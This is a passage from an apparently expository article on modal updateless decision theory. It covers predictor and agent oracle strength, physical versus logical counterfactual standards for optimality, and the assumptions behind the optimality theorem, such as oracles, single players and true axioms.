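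Both results also hold without finite searches. Jessica Taylor had the idea for a version in which both sides have oracles of different strength. The weaker axioms are now PA+Π₁, which is PA plus every true statement of the form "all numbers have property F", where a computer can check F for each number. "PA is consistent" is one such statement. No program can list these axioms, so searching for proofs in PA+Π₁ takes a more powerful oracle than searching for proofs in ZFC.

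Every statement that a proof search fails is of this form. The action of an agent that searches for proofs in ZFC depends only on which of its searches succeed, so PA+Π₁ settles it. If a search fails, that fact is an axiom, and if it succeeds, PA can check the proof it found. ZFC can prove all this, and it also proves that PA+Π₁ is sound, so the lemma holds again with PA+Π₁ in place of PA. The results match the earlier ones:

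| Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | PA | its default (one-boxing listed first) | $0 or $1,000 |
| ZFC, up to length N | PA | one box | $1,000,000 |
| PA | ZFC, up to length N | both boxes | $1,000 |
| ZFC | PA+Π₁ | one box | $1,000,000 |
| PA+Π₁ | ZFC | both boxes | $1,000 |

In both cases where the agent gets the million, the predictor can decide everything the agent's search depends on, and the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove that the predictor is right. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* likewise proposes PA+Π₁ for a predictor that modal UDT can't make wrong. Such a predictor would be right about the escalating agent in both of the post's problems, since that agent's choice also depends only on which of its searches succeed. But an agent that reasons in PA, or in PA plus a few consistency axioms, can't prove that the predictor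 is right, and the agents that get the million rely on that proof.

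## What counts as optimal, and what the theorem assumes

So far, "the best outcome" has meant the best outcome that any modal agent can get on the same problem. By that standard, modal UDT with PA does badly on the altered 5-and-10 problem, because it gets $5 and constant agent 1 gets $10. But constant agent 1 is a different agent, so we could also ask what modal UDT itself would have got if it had taken the other action.

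### Another agent or another action

Fallenstein distinguishes the two questions in *Third-person counterfactuals*. Under the *physical* standard, we replace the agent with another one and leave the rest of the problem unchanged. Under the *logical* standard, we keep the agent but suppose that its algorithm, and therefore every simulation of it, had a different output.

Modal UDT chooses its action by logical reasoning, but the optimality theorem is about whether that action is optimal by the physical standard. Easwaran, Soares and Fallenstein discussed both the logical and physical standards on the first morning of Easwaran's visit and picked the physical one because it looked easier. They were surprised to have a first version of the theorem soon afterwards. Fallenstein still thinks the logical question is the one that really matters.

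The two standards disagree about agent-punishing problems, which reward any player whose action differs from the target's. The target fails by the physical standard, since a constant agent that does something else gets outcome 1. It doesn't fail by the logical standard, because if it had acted differently, the copy of it inside the problem would have too, and their actions would still have matched. Skalse's last defense of taking the transparent box relies on the same reasoning.

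Fallenstein's preference makes sense if the aim is to judge how well an agent reasons. The physical standard is more relevant to someone choosing an agent for a given decision problem, because that person can actually replace one agent with another.

### Defining the logical standard by proof

The logical standard is harder to define because putting an agent into a problem produces a list of closed formulas in which nothing marks the agent's place. In Fallenstein's example, an agent with three actions always takes the third, so its formulas are ⊥, ⊥, ⊤. If one formula of the universe is ⊤ ∧ (⊥ ∨ ¬⊤), we can't tell which of its symbols stand for the agent.

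Nate Soares had run into this difficulty in *A different angle on UDT* (2015). Soares's procedure, GlobalUDT, takes a description of any universe and any agent in it and uses modal UDT's loop to work out what that agent should have done. As the background section described, its recommendations are good for modal UDT itself but not for a program that always plays Low. A commenter on the post describes a world that contains the agent and an identical program. Changing the agent, the other program or both gives three different results, and the commenter doubts that any of them is objectively right.

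Stronger axioms can make GlobalUDT's advice worse. Soares notes that a version based on ZFC would give bad advice to an agent that uses PA. For example, when the choice is between 5 and 10 dollars, with the 5 listed first, modal UDT with PA takes the 10, but PA can't prove that it does. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, so it also proves that the agent takes the 10 and not the 5. This vacuously implies "if the agent takes the 5, it gets $10", which is the first statement the loop tests, so GlobalUDT recommends the 5 to an agent that has correctly taken the 10.

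Fallenstein's definition excludes such spurious proofs. Action i *leads to* outcome j if

GL proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ, and GL does not prove ¬Aᵢ.

Since GL proves a closed formula exactly when it holds at every level, we can apply the definition by looking at the levels at which the agent takes action i:

- If it gets the same outcome j at all of them, action i leads to outcome j.
- If there are no such levels, the definition gives no answer. Fallenstein describes this as "not enough counterfactuals".
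- If it gets different outcomes at different levels, there is no answer either, because the counterfactuals are "ambiguous".

The definition therefore does not determine what would have happened if the program that always plays Low had played High. Fallenstein counts this as an advantage over GlobalUDT, which gives a wrong answer without warning.

The table below applies the definition to modal UDT with PA on problems from the earlier sections. The last column gives the verdict under the physical standard.

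| Problem | Action 1 leads to | Action 2 leads to | Does another agent get more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 or $10, with the $5 listed first | $5 | $10 | no |
| $5 or $10, with the $10 listed first | $10 | no answer (never taken) | no |
| Payout depends on the consistency of PA | no answer (ambiguous) | outcome 2 | yes |
| The problem that punishes this agent | outcome 2 | outcome 2 | yes |
| Altered 5-and-10 | $0 | $5 | yes |

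### Informative universes

An agent and its universe are *fully informative* if every action leads to some outcome. In that case we can call the agent optimal, by the logical standard, if no other action leads to a better outcome than the one it takes. Modal UDT is optimal in this sense whenever it and its universe are fully informative:

1. Let j be the best outcome that any action leads to, and let i be the lowest-numbered action that leads to it. PA proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ, so the loop stops at the pair (j,i) at the latest.
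2. Suppose it stopped earlier, at an action i′ and an outcome j′ better than j. Then PA would prove that i′ implies j′. Full informativeness means that PA does not prove that the agent avoids i′, so i′ would lead to j′. This contradicts the choice of j.
3. The loop therefore stops while it is considering outcome j. PA is sound, so the agent gets j.

This definition leaves out some cases in which modal UDT clearly does well, such as the second row of the table. There, PA proves that the agent takes the $10, so the definition doesn't assign an outcome to taking the $5. Fallenstein therefore calls an agent and its universe *sufficiently informative* if they are fully informative or if PA proves, for some action i, that Aᵢ → U₁. In the second case, the loop stops while considering outcome 1, and by soundness the agent gets outcome 1, which is the best possible outcome.

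If PA rules out an action, it also proves that this action implies outcome 1, so the condition holds automatically. The condition can fail only if some action is ambiguous, as in the third row.

Fallenstein calls the informative-universe result "rather trivial", because modal UDT looks for provable implications and acts on the best one, and optimality is defined by the same implications. Slepnev had already noted in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* that the original agent is optimal relative to its own formal system, in the sense that if the system proves an action is best, the agent takes it. The main theorem is less circular because the true action-outcome map doesn't depend on what the agent can prove. But the informative-universe result doesn't require the problem to be extensional, so it also covers worlds with predictors.

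### A wrong verdict without a warning

The altered 5-and-10 problem is one of those worlds. Modal UDT with PA takes action 1 only at level 0, where it gets nothing. Both actions therefore lead to a definite outcome, and the choice of $5 over $0 satisfies the definition.

Fallenstein constructed the problem to show that the definition itself is flawed. When the payout depends on the consistency of PA, modal UDT also gets the worse outcome, but that problem is ambiguous under the definition, which therefore yields no verdict. This problem is not ambiguous under the definition, yet any agent that really took action 1 would get $10.

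The implicit chicken rule causes the trouble. Under the definition, the value of action 1 depends on the situations in which the agent takes it, and the rule makes the agent take it in only one, where PA "proves" that the agent won't. In this decision problem, that is exactly the situation in which action 1 yields no utility.

Something similar happens with probabilities. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that almost certainly takes a poor action and takes the best one only if cosmic rays disturb it. If it takes the best action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a large sum to be reset. The best action can therefore look worse than the poor one when each is judged by what happens if the agent takes it.

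A test based on the length of proofs has the same problem. Garrabrant informally conjectured that "if φ, then ψ" is a legitimate counterfactual if it has a much shorter proof than "if φ, then not ψ". *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* uses a problem like the altered 5-and-10. Suppose we add to PA the statement that the agent takes action 1 and gets more than nothing. The resulting theory proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets nothing. The opposite conditional has no proof of any length, because if PA were inconsistent the agent would take action 1 and get nothing. Under the conjecture, "if the agent takes action 1, it gets nothing" is therefore a legitimate counterfactual, however much shorter we require its proof to be.

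### Allowing stronger axioms

LaVictoire's broader definition lets the proof of Aᵢ → Uⱼ use any true closed formula φ that doesn't rule out action i. This definition inspired the agent that has every consistency axiom. Fallenstein's reply restricted φ to the consistency axioms.

The restriction to consistency axioms is necessary because, with arbitrary true formulas, one action can lead to two outcomes. When the payout depends on the consistency of PA, modal UDT with PA takes action 1 at level 0, where it gets outcome 2, and at level 2, where it gets outcome 1. The axiom ¬□⊥ excludes level 0, so action 1 leads to outcome 1. The formula □□□⊥ → □□⊥ is also true, and it fails only at level 2, so if we use it as φ, action 1 leads to outcome 2.

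An action leads to whatever the agent gets at the highest level at which it takes that action. This outcome is unique because consistency axioms exclude levels only from the bottom up. For the action the agent settles on, it is the outcome the agent actually gets.

The new definition removes the ambiguity from the third row of the table. Action 1 now leads to outcome 1, so modal UDT with PA should have taken it, and the logical and physical standards give the same result. The result for the agent-punishing problem is unchanged, since the target gets outcome 2 at every level.

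The proposal also leaves the verdict on the altered 5-and-10 problem unchanged, though this is the case that most needs repair. The agent takes action 1 only at level 0. Adding any consistency axiom that excludes level 0 also lets us prove that the agent never takes action 1, which leaves no answer about what action 1 would pay. PA is the only theory in the sequence that gives an answer, and its answer is $0. We have to know that PA is sound to see that action 1 would actually pay $10, but anyone who knows this can also work out that the agent takes action 2.

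This discussion does not seem to have produced a definition that handles all these cases. The main theorem avoids the difficulty by using the physical standard. But besides provable extensionality, it assumes an oracle, a fully known world written as modal formulas, a single player, true axioms, and someone who chooses the axioms after seeing the problem.

### The oracle and the version with bounded proofs

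An agent without an oracle has to limit the length of the proofs it searches. The original version of the theorem covered such agents, but very little about it is public. In January 2015, Fallenstein promised to post it another time, but no such post seems to have followed. The public descriptions don't state the theorem exactly or estimate how long the search must be.

The short proof of the modal theorem suggests what a bounded version could look like, at least for problems without boxes. Let N be the maximum proof length. The second half of the argument doesn't depend on N, because any conditional the agent acts on is true. The first half needs a proof of length at most N that the best action leads to the best outcome. That proof includes the agent's code, which contains N, but writing N takes only about log N symbols. The proof should therefore grow much more slowly than N, and a large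 enough N would work. How large depends on the problem, so N would be another parameter to choose.

If the problem contains boxes, the world would still need an oracle to determine the payout after we remove the agent's oracle. To avoid this, we would also have to limit the proofs that the problem refers to.

Other researchers have given up proof as the basis of choice. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) object that the dominant theories of rational choice assume an agent that can carry out every relevant computation. Their agents face decision problems repeatedly and learn which hypotheses about rewards to trust. This approach loses what makes the modal theorem attractive, its guarantee for a single decision.

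### A known world in the form of a formula

A modal UDT agent knows the formulas of its world, which contain no uncertainty. If the outcome depends partly on chance, there is often no proof that an action leads to a particular outcome. The natural replacement is to compare expected utilities conditional on each action. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this conditional expectation is undefined for an action the agent assigns probability zero. The obvious analogue of playing chicken is to take any action that has probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that, in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this may raise the action's probability only to an infinitesimal.

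Even a world without chance may not be expressible in GL. About seven years after the halting-oracle model, Slepnev was still happy to have come up with modal UDT but thought the idea couldn't be developed further. He wrote that our world doesn't look like a modal formula and is more like a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change step by step according to a simple rule. He saw this as the reason for research on logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time.

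The person Slepnev was talking to objected that one can build computers inside a cellular automaton such as Conway's Game of Life, so one could also place access points to a provability oracle across the grid for the agents to use. But the oracle would have to come from outside the automaton. A computer can simulate any finite region of the Game of Life for any number of steps, so no pattern of cells can do what a halting oracle does.

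Part of the theorem still holds outside GL. If the world is a finite computation that runs the agent, and PA can prove which parts of it are the agent, PA can also prove what each action leads to. Slepnev's first model worked this way. The depth bound no longer holds, because outside GL "outcome j occurs" could be any sentence of arithmetic. There may be no n for which PA+n settles such a sentence, and no algorithm can find the missing axiom in every case.

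### A single player

Slepnev also replied that two such agents in one world would be unpredictable to each other, and that neither would find enough counterfactuals to choose an action. He concluded that we should give up hope of getting game theory from a theory of single-player decisions without further work.

For example, suppose two copies of modal UDT with PA play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs from the background section. If the copies are identical, both cooperate. Now suppose they differ only in that agent A tries cooperation first and agent B tries defection first.

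| Level | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | defects | defects | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | defects | cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | default | default | depends on the defaults | depends on the defaults |

By level 4, each agent has received two different payoffs from each action, so all tests fail and both agents take their default actions from then on. If each agent's default is the action it tries first, A cooperates, B defects, and A gets nothing. The optimality theorem doesn't apply, because B's action depends on what PA can prove about A's action.

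The theorem can also apply to a game and still give an uncomfortable result. Soares and Fallenstein discuss the number-naming game from the section on agent-punishing problems, with a human in place of the rock. The human has heard that UDT is a powerful predictor and writes down 9 without simulating anything. The agent predicts this and writes down 1. If we treat the human's 9 as a fixed part of the world, the problem is extensional, $1 is the best available outcome, and the agent is optimal. But the human wrote down 9 only because the agent was so good at predicting. The theorem covers the agent's response to the 9, but not the effect of the agent's reputation on the human's choice.

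### True axioms, chosen after the problem

The proof requires the agent's axioms to be true. All the consistency axioms are true if PA is sound, so the main risk is a mistake in writing φ by hand. For a problem without boxes, PA already proves the true map, so a mistake in φ makes the axioms contradict each other. The agent can then prove anything, so its first test succeeds and it takes action 1 whatever the problem is.

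If the axioms are true but too weak, the agent still has the weaker guarantee from Christiano's version of the theorem.

The last assumption is that n is chosen after the problem is fixed, since anyone who knows n in advance can write a problem on which modal UDT with PA+n fails to get the best outcome. The depth bound makes this choice mechanical, because it only requires counting nested boxes. A program that reads the problem's formulas, finds that the boxes are nested d deep, and then runs modal UDT with PA+d gets the best outcome on every provably extensional problem that GL can express. Fallenstein's construction doesn't apply to this program because it only covers modal decision theories, which are fixed lists of formulas and so cannot count the boxes in the text of the problem.
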